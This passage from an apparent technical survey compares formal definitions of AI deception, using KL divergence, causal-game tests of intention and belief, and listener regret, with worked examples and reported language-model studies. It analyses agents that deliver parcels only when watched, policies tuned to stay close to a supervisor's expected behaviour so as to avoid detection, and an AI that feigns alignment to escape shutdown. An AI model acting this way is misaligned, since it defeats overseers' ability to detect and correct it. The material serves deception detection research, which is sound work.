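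### Closeness to an expected policy

Unlike the observer in the network example, a supervisor who has given the agent instructions has a prior expectation of how it should behave. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) defines deception for this case. The supervisor gives the agent a reference policy and sees which states the agent passes through, but not its actions. The agent aims to complete a different task with at least a given probability. It deceives the supervisor by making its paths look as though the reference policy had produced them.

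Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a path ξ has probability q(ξ) under the agent's policy and q₀(ξ) under the reference policy, then

KL(agent ‖ reference) = Σ q(ξ) ln( q(ξ) / q₀(ξ) )

The divergence is a sum over all paths the agent might take. It is zero if the two policies give each path the same probability, and infinite if the agent sometimes takes a path that the reference policy never produces. The best deceptive policy has the lowest divergence among those that achieve the agent's task with the required probability.

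The logarithm in the formula is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a path supports the agent's policy over the reference policy as an explanation. The divergence is the average of this ratio when the agent follows its own policy, so it measures how much evidence the supervisor can expect from one run.

#### The four-state example

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then lands in one of three other states. The supervisor instructs it always to take a certain action, but the agent's goal is to reach state s₃ with probability at least 0.2. Karabag and colleagues report a divergence of 2.30 if the agent always takes another action that leads directly to s₃. The divergence is 0.04 if it takes that action only 11 per cent of the time and otherwise follows instructions. Both values follow if the instructed action leads to s₃ with probability 0.1 and the other action always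 does.

An agent that always takes the direct action ends every run at s₃, which happens with probability 0.1 under the reference policy. The divergence is therefore

1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

For the mixture, let w be the probability of the direct action. The agent needs

0.1(1 − w) + w = 0.2

so w = 1/9, or about 11 per cent. It lands somewhere other than s₃ with probability 0.8, compared with 0.9 under the reference policy. Mixing reduces the probabilities of the other two states in the same proportion, so we can treat them as one outcome:

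0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Each run that ends at s₃ adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the evidence against the agent, and each other run subtracts about 0.12. If the supervisor wants results that are 20 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the reference policy, the total log-likelihood ratio must reach ln 20, or about 3.00. If the runs are independent, its expected value after n runs is 0.0444n, which reaches ln 20 when n is about 67.5, so the supervisor needs 68 runs. By then the agent has reached s₃ about 14 times on average, compared with about 7 for an agent that follows instructions.

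| Share of direct actions | Probability of reaching s₃ | KL divergence | Runs until the expected ratio reaches ln 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | never |
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.044 | 68 |
| 4/9 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.303 | 2 |

These are averages, so the supervisor could detect the agent earlier or later by chance. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows which alternative policy to compare with the reference.

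The first row shows a weakness of the measure as a definition of deception. If the agent wanted to reach s₃ with probability only 0.1, its best deceptive policy would be to follow its instructions exactly, so no test of its behaviour could distinguish it from an obedient agent.

#### What the supervisor can do

A supervisor who knows the agent's aim can choose a different reference policy. In the four-state example, suppose the supervisor only needs the agent to reach one of the other two states with probability at least 0.9. The instructed action achieves this, but it has a 10 per cent chance of leading to s₃, so a visit there doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed. A third action also meets the requirement and never leads to s₃. If the reference policy always takes this action, any policy that sometimes reaches s₃ has infinite divergence from it, and a single visit proves that the agent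 deviated.

If no such action exists, the supervisor's best reference policy is not always the one least likely to achieve the agent's task. Karabag and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent has to reach one of two target states. Its only suitable action leads to the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. The supervisor can choose between two other actions, here called A and B.

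| Reference action | First target | Second target | Neither | Agent's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |

Action B reaches a target less often than action A, but A makes the agent easier to detect. The agent lands on the second target 60 per cent of the time, while A leads there only 8 per cent of the time. The divergence includes this difference, which would not show up in a record of only whether the agent reached either target.

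Strict instructions also make deviations easier to detect. In a larger example, an agent moves around a grid where 30 per cent of moves go in an unintended direction, and it aims to reach a forbidden square with probability 0.3. One reference policy follows almost the same path every time and reaches that square by accident about 3 times in 100,000. The agent's lowest possible divergence from this policy is 2.975. With a looser reference policy, which reaches the square about 7 times in 1,000, the lowest possible divergence is 0.899, because a detour is easier to attribute to chance when the expected behaviour already varies.

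In this example, the agent follows the first reference policy closely until it has completed part of the supervisor's task, then heads for the forbidden square. The total divergence is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the divergence between the two policies' next moves. A developer can therefore see where the agent departs from its instructions, which is the kind of information C(π, x) provides. A yes-or-no test based on these contributions would require a threshold, and the total shrinks when the task becomes one part of a larger mixture.

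#### The delivery example

The divergence of D depends on what the supervisor's records contain. Suppose the reference policy is H, which always delivers. If the records show whether each parcel was watched and whether it arrived, D's divergence is infinite, because H never loses an unwatched parcel. If the records list only watched parcels, the divergence is zero.

Suppose instead that the supervisor expects an honest agent that fumbles one parcel in fifty, and the records cover every parcel. An agent that delivers a watched parcel is 1/0.98 times as likely to be D as the expected agent would suggest, and one that loses an unwatched parcel is 50 times as likely. D's divergence per parcel is

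0.99 ln(1 / 0.98) + 0.01 ln(50) ≈ 0.020 + 0.039 = 0.059

At this rate, the expected log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 20 after 51 parcels. But a third of the divergence comes from D's perfect record with watched parcels. H also has a divergence of 0.020 from the expected agent, only because it is more reliable. KL divergence measures how unexpected an agent's behaviour is, regardless of intention or harm, and unexpected behaviour may be an improvement. In another example from Karabag and colleagues, the "deceptive" agent patrols a high-crime intersection in San Francisco while trying to look like an average driver.

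### A modelled observer and a known goal

All of these definitions need a model of the observer. The robbers' policy, for example, depends on how quickly the police change their minds. Ornik and Topcu found that small errors in the assumed value of p made little difference, but errors of more than 0.1 could reduce the robbers' reward considerably. The robbers also did worse when they could not see what the police believed. These police have no memory, so the same trick works on them every time, but the policy might not deceive an observer who remembers the last cycle.

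Liu and colleagues think a designer's model of the observer is unlikely to be accurate, so neither of their two methods includes an explicit one. But their ambiguous agent still estimates how likely each candidate reward function would seem, and Lewis and Miller describe this estimate as a proxy for the observer's beliefs. They argue that ambiguity works against any observer, because an action that serves two goals equally well cannot reveal which one the agent has. Using KL divergence removes the need to model beliefs, but it requires a reference policy and a precise statement of what the supervisor can see.

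The definitions also assume that someone knows the agent's true goal. This is reasonable for a designer who gives the agent a goal and wants to hide it from others. An evaluator who has only a trained policy may not know its goal, or whether it has one, and in a case of suspected deceptive alignment, the goal is what the evaluator is trying to discover. Without knowing the goal, the evaluator cannot calculate an exaggeration cost or a simulation score, or check whether an observer's conclusion is false. The evaluator can still calculate entropy and KL divergence, but entropy measures only uncertainty, and KL divergence does not show whether the agent departs from the reference policy to pursue another task.

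## Definitions by false belief, intention and harm

An evaluator who does not know an agent's goal can still examine how the agent affected the person it dealt with. Three definitions published between 2023 and 2025 are based on this effect, which is either a false belief or a loss the person suffered by listening to the agent. They differ on whether the agent must have intended the effect and whether it must have benefited, so the same policy can be deceptive under one definition and not under another.

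### Intentionally causing a false belief

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023) adopt a definition from philosophy, in which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They express it in structural causal games, which are diagrams whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs. The arrows show what influences what and what each agent observes before deciding. These games can represent MDPs and can be used to work out how the agents would act if part of the game were different.

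In such a game, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The last condition separates deception from persuasion. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* explains that an agent persuading someone of φ acts as though φ were true, while a deceiver does not.

Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is controversial, so *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines both by how an agent's decisions would change if the facts or its information were different. The paper illustrates this with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gets a utility of 1 for attacking a weak S or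 not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack. Whether or not T attacks, S also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

| S's policy | T's policy | S's payoff when strong | S's payoff when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | attack only if S retreats | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend only if strong | attack only if S retreats | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
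| Always defend | never attack | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend only if strong | never attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If T attacks only when S retreats, S does best by always defending. T cannot improve on this policy, because not attacking an S that always defends is right nine times in ten. When S is weak, it deceives T about the proposition "S is strong".

#### The test for belief

An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. T does not attack. It would also not attack if it saw that S was strong, but it would attack if it saw that S was weak, so T believes that S is strong. This belief is false when S is weak. The definition counts it as a belief even if T assigns a probability of only 0.9 to S being strong, because T acts as if it were certain.

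Some beliefs never show up in behaviour. If T were a pacifist who would spare even a weak S, it would make the same decision whether S was weak or strong, and the test would find no belief about S's strength. By this definition, S could not then deceive T about its strength, even if T was confident and wrong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs or intentions, and that a yes-or-no notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous one.

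By the same test, S does not count as believing that it is strong, because it defends whether or not it is strong. The third condition therefore holds. It also holds for any other agent whose actions do not depend on the facts, so in such cases whether the agent counts as deceptive depends on intention.

#### The test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed the account of intention further. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose that the agent follows π and could have followed π′. It intends a set of outcomes if

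V(π) ≤ V(π′, with those outcomes guaranteed)

and no smaller set of outcomes, or of situations in which they are guaranteed, would be enough. Here V is the value of a policy by the agent's own payoffs.

In the war game, π is "always defend", with a value of 2.9, and π′ is the honest policy, with a value of 2.8, so S prefers π. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3.0, so S defends in order to prevent an attack. The honest policy reaches 3.0 even if this outcome is guaranteed only when S is weak, because a strong S defends under the honest policy and T does not attack it. S therefore intends to prevent the attack only when it is weak.

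Requiring that no smaller set be enough excludes side effects. In another example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would still start it if the loss of the car were guaranteed. He therefore intends to collect the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

Intention and belief together also exclude honest mistakes. Suppose one submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine turns the wrong way. The sender intended to influence the other submarine's course but did not intend the wrong turn, so it has not deceived anyone. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in intends the player to accept the call, but has not deceived the player because the umpire believes it too.

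The formula requires the agent's payoffs, which an evaluator may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based only on behaviour. The evaluator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent finds the best policy after any change to its environment and switches policies only for a strict gain.

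Researchers applied the definition of intention to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it directly in front of an agent trained this way, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself the reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it did intend to get the coin.

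#### Experiments with language models

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, then a current OpenAI model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. In a game where GPT-4 had to make the user say "banana", it stopped giving hints once the user said it, but continued if the user said "apple".

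The test gave a misleading result in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the subject of the text. Changing the prompt to guarantee an outcome also gives the model new information, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

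*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also takes a functional view of belief, but points out that context easily changes what a language model believes, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A prompt meant to reveal a belief may therefore create one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) addresses this by asking a model several related questions and checking whether its answers express the same belief. Larger models were consistent more often.

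The language models in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* had the goal of being evaluated as truthful, which is different from being truthful. Ward and colleagues derived conditions on the arrows of a causal diagram that indicate when deception can arise, and reported that using these conditions reduced deception in language models and reinforcement learning agents. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and from there to its payoff.

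### Harm to the listener

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues (2024) measure deception by what the listener loses, without considering the speaker's intentions. They argue that checking whether statements are true is not enough, because a speaker can't mention everything, true statements can mislead, and a false statement may correct a worse error or lead the listener to a better choice.

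Their model is a partially observable MDP in which the speaker's actions are messages. The state includes the facts, s, the listener's beliefs about them, and the listener's assumptions about how the speaker talks. After a message a, the listener revises the probability of each possible state of the world:

new belief in s ∝ (assumed probability of a, given s) × (old belief in s)

The listener then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The degree of deception is the listener's regret:

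regret = (reward from acting on the old beliefs) − (reward from acting on the new ones)

Both rewards are expected values calculated with the true facts. A speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, neutral if zero, and altruistic if negative. The published equation contradicts this explanation by subtracting in the opposite order, so the formula above reverses the subtraction. "Reward" can mean the listener's success at a task or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

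#### A true but misleading statement

Suppose an agent tells its supervisor, "I deliver every watched parcel." This is true of H, which always delivers, and D, which delivers only when watched, but false of N, which never delivers. The supervisor initially gives these policies probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and assumes that the agent tells the truth with probability 0.9.

| Agent's policy | Old belief | Assumed probability of the statement | Product | New belief |
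|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| N | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by this total gives the new beliefs. The supervisor's probability that unwatched parcels arrive equals the probability of H, which has risen from 0.4 to 0.72.

The supervisor now decides whether to send an unwatched parcel. A delivery is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and sending nothing is worth 0. Under the old beliefs, sending has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the supervisor would not send the parcel. Under the new beliefs, the expected value is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, so the supervisor sends it. If the agent is D, the parcel is lost and the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1, so by this measure the statement was deceptive even though it was true. If H makes the same statement, the parcel arrives and the regret is 0 − 1 = −1.

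Measuring beliefs can give a different answer. D's statement made the supervisor more confident that watched parcels arrive, which is true, and that unwatched parcels arrive, which is false.

| Fact | Truth for D | Old belief | New belief | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched parcels arrive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Unwatched parcels arrive | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
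| Total | | | | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The total error has fallen by 0.08, so D counts as slightly altruistic if both facts have equal weight. If only the fact about unwatched parcels matters, the error has risen by 0.32 and D is deceptive. The result depends on which facts the definition includes and how much weight each has. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open how to judge a message that makes someone's beliefs worse overall but improves the ones that matter for the task.

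The reward measure can also miss an increase in false belief. If losing a parcel gave a reward of −0.5, the supervisor would have sent it even under the old beliefs, since the expected reward would be 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. D's statement would then not have changed the decision, so the regret would be 0 even though the supervisor is now more confident of something false.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measures with human judgement by asking 50 people to rate how deceptive speakers were in conversations between a house seller and a buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, and two co-workers. The table gives the correlation of each measure with these ratings.

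| Conversation | Loss of reward | Loss of accurate beliefs | Both combined | Ratings by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed changes in belief more closely than losses of reward. The combined measure did best, but Abdulhai and colleagues used regression to weight its two parts, which may explain some of its advantage. Even this measure left much of the variation in the ratings unexplained, especially for nutrition.

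#### The 2025 dialogue study

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole conversations between language models. One model played a potentially deceptive speaker and another a trusting listener. The tasks were to persuade a buyer to view a house, persuade a patient to live healthily, persuade someone to donate to charity, and bargain over a set of items. The study compared eight models, including GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since surpassed all eight.

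The main measure, belief misalignment, uses the same errors as the parcel example:

misalignment = (total error after the conversation − total error before it) / (number of speaker's messages)

A language model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation. The study also tried several older measures. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, and belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings.

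| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Total change in the listener's beliefs, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages a judging model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages that contain falsehoods | 0.609 |
| Judging model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

With only 60 conversations, the order of the top two measures is uncertain. If the conversations are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. It is surprising that the two results are so close, because the second measure treats a speaker who corrects an error the same as one who creates it.

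The study's headline finding is that models deceived in about 26 per cent of messages without being instructed to. This figure equals the share of messages that the judging model called deceptive, averaged over the four tasks, so it does not come from the new measure. On that measure, which is scaled from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.41. The meaning of this score depends on the rescaling, because misalignment is negative when a conversation improves the listener's beliefs. With a linear rescaling, for example, 0.5 would mean no change. The paper also reports a deception rate of 43 per cent for models trained with human feedback, but this is close to those models' average misalignment score, so it is probably not comparable with the 26 per cent. Instructing models to deceive raised their deceptiveness by up to 31 per cent.

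Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and usually includes human feedback, had mixed effects. The table compares the Llama models before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
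| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Misalignment fell in the nutrition and charity tasks but rose in the house sale, where a seller has the most to gain from a flattering description. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the untuned models may have misled less in the house sale because they were less skilled at the strategy it requires.

They then trained the smaller Llama model on the house task with reinforcement learning that penalised misalignment. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, 77.6 per cent below the instruction-tuned version's. Its task success also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40, although the paper describes this drop as insignificant. Training only on a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but kept task success at 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable, since the larger Llama model still scored 0.75 with that instruction.

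### Benefit to the signaller, without intention

The survey *AI Deception* proposes a definition based on research into animal signals, where biologists also need to describe deception without knowing what an animal intends. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

1. the receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so;
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief;
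3. the receiver's belief does not match the signaller's.

The benefit may be direct or indirect, and immediate or delayed. In the survey, sustained deception is a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits the signaller.

The survey leaves intention out of its definition of deception because it is unclear whether models have intentions. Some researchers treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of what it intends, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The effects of a signal are easier to test, because an experimenter can change the signal and observe what the receiver does. The survey still considers intention useful where a model has an explicit hostile goal.

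Because the definition does not require intention, it must exclude accidents another way. Suppose a model invents an academic reference and the user, impressed, gives it a high rating. The survey counts this as deception only if the model produces such references more often when they are rewarded, does so consistently in similar situations, and thereby changes what users believe and do.

The definition drops intention but keeps belief, since its third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's rather than with the truth. Suppose a model believes A is the correct answer but says B to please a user, and B happens to be right. The user now has a true belief, so the model has not deceived them under the definitions of Ward et al. or Abdulhai et al. It has deceived them under the survey's conditions if it benefits from the user's approval.

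An earlier definition from Ward's group, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), required neither belief nor intention. It concerned whether an agent has an incentive to deceive. The main example is an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human. It earns 1 for acting according to its type and loses 1 otherwise, and it gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. If the human shuts down any AI that does not help, an AI that helps only when aligned averages (11 − 9) / 2 = 1, while one that always helps averages (11 + 9) / 2 = 10. The AI has an incentive to deceive because the human would act differently after seeing its type, and the AI could then no longer influence the human's decision. The definition also covers an AI that denies a human access to information that the AI itself lacks.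 The later conditions on belief and intention are better suited to excluding this case.

### Writing the definitions as predicates

Each definition can take the form C(π, x) if the state x contains enough information and C includes a model of the observer. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote a program that does this for the definition by intention. Its inputs are a causal game, the policies of S and T, a reference policy for S and a proposition φ. For each possible setting x of the chance events, such as "S is weak", it evaluates

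C(π, x) = (S intends T's decision) and (T believes φ) and (φ is false) and (S does not believe φ)

It returns "true" for the policy as soon as one setting passes, which is Hubinger's rule that one deceptive state is enough.

Sahbane and colleagues used the program during training to reject any deceptive policy. In the war game, an agent without this check learned to defend every time, while an agent with it learned the honest policy. Cutting the causal link from S's action to T's decision during training also worked. In a second game, S could earn rewards only by influencing T's decision, and could occasionally earn more by misleading T. Cutting the link there left S with nothing to learn, but the agent with the check again found the best honest policy. Both games had a single step, few settings and a fixed policy for T. Checking every setting would quickly become impractical in larger tasks.

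For the definition by harm, x must contain the facts, the listener's beliefs and the listener's assumptions about the speaker, as it does in the 2024 model. Then

C(π, x) is true if the listener's regret from π at x is greater than 0

For the survey's definition, x must also include the signaller's beliefs, and C needs the signaller's payoffs to check whether the signaller benefits. Sustained deception depends on a series of signals, so x would also have to include the interaction history.

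| Information needed | Ward and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues | *AI Deception* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's beliefs | yes, from its behaviour | no | yes |
| Agent's payoffs | yes, or how its policy would adapt | no | yes |
| Observer's beliefs | whether the observer acts as if φ were true | a probability for each fact | yes |
| Observer's reward | no, if the observer's policy is known | yes, unless only beliefs count | enough to judge whether the action is rational |
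| Truth of the matter | yes | yes | no, if the agent's beliefs are known |

The agent's payoffs are the hardest item to supply from an MDP. The reward r encodes the developer's goal, and a deceptively aligned model has a different one. If one agent follows D to keep parcels and another follows it because of a faulty sensor, C can distinguish them only if someone supplies their goals separately. Observing how each agent adapts to a changed environment might reveal the difference, but a policy for the original task does not contain that information. Regret is the same for both agents, which makes it easier to calculate but unable to separate deception from malfunction.

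The definitions also compare the agent's behaviour with different alternatives. In the war game, the intention test compares it with an honest policy, while regret compares it with saying nothing. T would also spare S if S said nothing, because S is probably strong, so S's policy of always defending causes T no regret over rewards. If T knows this policy, the signal does not change T's beliefs either. S then counts as neutral, although Ward and colleagues use this game to illustrate deception.

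In the original delivery example, none of the three definitions applies to D, because the supervisor makes no decision for D to influence. Suppose instead that the supervisor can choose whether to send unwatched parcels, and sends them after seeing a watched one arrive. D is then deceptive under the regret definition in the watched state, where its good behaviour earns the supervisor's misplaced trust. The parcel predicate is true only in the unwatched state, where D keeps the parcel. Under the other two definitions, whether D is deceptive depends on whether it gains from the parcels it keeps.

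## Difficulties in specifying the test

A courier who lies about a parcel and then sells it is deceptive by most definitions. The definitions disagree about less typical cases, and each disagreement corresponds to a choice that anyone writing a predicate must make. The table applies six definitions to six such cases. Belief-dependent reward comes from Ornik and Topcu, divergence from Karabag and colleagues, regret from Abdulhai and colleagues, and benefit to the signaller from the survey *AI Deception*. Intended false belief uses the intention test of Ward and colleagues. Divergence is a number, so "yes" in that row means only that the policy departs noticeably from the one the supervisor expects.

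| Definition | Dark rooms | States that never occur | Open harm | Misleading truth | Observer's own mistake | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel predicate | D and M | yes, if X includes them | yes | ignores statements | no | does not apply |
| Belief-dependent reward | D only | no | if openness pays | yes | no | yes |
| Divergence | D and M | no | yes | no | depends on the reference | no, if the opponent expects bluffs |
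| Intended false belief | D only | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Listener's regret | D and M | no | no | yes | yes | yes for one hand, no on average |
| Benefit to the signaller | D only | no | no | yes | only if rewards sustain it | yes |

### A fault that looks like theft

In the version of the delivery example where the supervisor chooses whether to send unwatched parcels, the unwatched rooms might also be dark. D sees well in the dark and keeps the unwatched parcels to sell them. Another agent, M, tries to deliver every parcel, but its camera needs light, so in a dark room the parcel stays on its rack. Both agents deliver when watched and keep the parcel when unwatched, so they have the same policy, and every predicate on policies and states gives them the same result. A developer can make C true here and wrongly accuse M, or make it false and miss D. Some of the definitions distinguish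 the two agents by what each one wants or gains.

Some cases remain unclear even with that information. Suppose a third agent skips unwatched parcels to save its battery. It knows that the supervisor is drawing the wrong conclusion, but it would skip them even if he knew the truth. His false belief is a side effect, and the test of Ward and colleagues excludes side effects, however predictable. They contrast this "direct intent" with indirect intent, a legal notion that includes the almost certain side effects of what someone intends. The agent would be deceptive by that standard.

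A larger task can separate D from M without any information about goals. If light and supervision vary independently, the two agents have different policies:

| Room | D | M |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and lit | deliver | deliver |
| Watched and dark | deliver | keep |
| Unwatched and lit | keep | deliver |
| Unwatched and dark | keep | keep |

But the larger task has the same difficulty. An agent whose software crashes whenever the supervisor's terminal is offline would match D in all four rooms. For any fixed X, some fault could produce the same actions as a deceptive plan, so adding states can rule out some innocent explanations but never all of them.

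### Outputs in states that never occur

A minimal circuit has to perform well only on inputs that affect its value. On other inputs, its output is whatever the smallest arrangement of gates happens to produce. In the delivery rounds, for example, only four of the eight possible inputs occur, and they don't include unwatched north and east rounds. If the required value is above 0.9, three circuits tie for smallest, each with one gate.

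| Circuit | North, unwatched | East, unwatched | Parcel predicate over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| watched OR first round bit | keep | deliver | true |
| watched OR second round bit | deliver | keep | true |
| first round bit OR second round bit | deliver | deliver | false |

All three deliver every parcel they will ever receive. But if X contains all eight inputs, two of them are deceptive under Hubinger's rule. A proof that minimal circuits are deceptive would be uninteresting if it relied on states that cannot occur, so the deceptive state in T_bad should be one that can.

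Most of the other definitions automatically exclude such states. The divergence weights each state by its expected number of visits, which is zero for these states. Under the intention test, an agent that would earn just as much from an honest policy has no reason to prefer its own, so it intends nothing by the difference. Regret over rewards is also zero because the supervisor never loses a parcel. Regret over beliefs could still be positive if the relevant facts include what the agent *would* do on an unwatched north round.

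As with the reachable-state test, excluding these states is safe only if they cannot occur after training either.

### Harm without a false belief

Suppose an agent announces, "I keep unwatched parcels," and then does so. Nobody holds a false belief about it, so it is not deceptive under definitions that require a false belief. The parcel predicate is still true of it, because the predicate compares only deliveries. The agent's divergence from the reference policy H is also high at first, but it falls to zero if the supervisor believes the announcement and changes H to match, even though he loses just as many parcels.

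An agent can exploit someone's beliefs by being open. Suppose it threatens to keep a parcel unless the supervisor pays a fee of 0.3, and means it. The threat is true, but under Ornik and Topcu's definition it is still deception if the agent uses its knowledge of how the supervisor's beliefs affect its reward. Under a definition based on regret, the agent counts as altruistic. If a delivery is worth 1 to the supervisor and a loss −1, a supervisor who ignores the threat gets −1 and one who believes it and pays gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the regret is −1 − 0.7 = −1.7.

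Hubinger's informal description of deceptive behaviour as a malign failure would include open theft, because the agent competently pursues an objective that nobody intended. A definition based on false belief is narrower, so a developer who uses it instead needs a separate test for open misconduct.

### True statements and omissions

The parcel predicate gives the same result whether or not D makes its true but misleading statement, "I deliver every watched parcel." The statement also adds nothing to the divergence if the expected agent, H, would say the same.

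Logicians have also tried to define deception that uses true evidence. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews a definition that requires the speaker to communicate evidence he believes. The review agrees that a speaker can deceive without departing from the truth, but objects to this requirement. D's statement meets the requirement, but an ordinary lie does not.

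Omissions are harder to score. The formal model in Abdulhai and colleagues' 2025 dialogue study divides a message into separate facts, each of which the speaker affirms, denies or omits. The listener assumes that anything stated is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and draws no conclusion from silence. Suppose a seller truthfully calls a damp house freshly painted without mentioning the damp. If the buyer considers paint and damp unrelated, his belief about damp stays the same, and the model's measure of deception about it is zero. If he thinks that 60 per cent of all houses are dry but 90 per cent of freshly painted ones are, the true statement raises his error about the damp from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The house and the seller's words are the same in both cases, so only the buyer's prior beliefs account for the different results.

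### The observer's own mistake

Suppose H shows a green lamp after each delivery, as its manual specifies. The supervisor has misread the manual, thinks green means the parcel is lost, and sends a replacement at a cost of 1. Without the lamp he would have sent nothing, so his regret is 1 and H is deceptive by that measure. The measure uses the listener's assumptions about how the speaker communicates and does not require them to be reasonable.

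Divergence depends on which reference policy the evaluator chooses. Karabag and colleagues describe the reference policy as the supervisor's instructions and, more broadly, as the behaviour he expects. The two differ in this example. H follows its instructions exactly, but a supervisor who expects a red lamp after a delivery would consider the green one impossible.

According to Abdulhai and colleagues, philosophers have long disagreed about such cases. Critics have called the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad because it also covers accidents. Some therefore require intention, while others accept that someone can deceive without believing that the claim is false. A third view is that letting a person remain mistaken can be deception. On that view, H would become deceptive if it noticed the misreading and kept quiet to earn a second delivery fee. The intention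 test would also count this as deception, since H would have no reason to stay silent if the second fee were certain. Regret from the silence would be zero, because it changes no beliefs.

The opposite case is an agent that tries to mislead someone and fails. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as an attempt to systematically cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. D could therefore be strategically deceptive even if the supervisor has a hidden camera and knows everything D does. Under the definitions based on false belief and regret, D would not be deceptive in that case. This matters for a safety argument because a more capable version of the same agent might succeed.

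### A bluff within the rules

Two players compete for a pot of 1. The first player's hand is strong or weak with equal probability, and the second player's hand beats only the weak one. The first player bets 1 with every strong hand and with half of the weak ones. After a bet, the hand is strong with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

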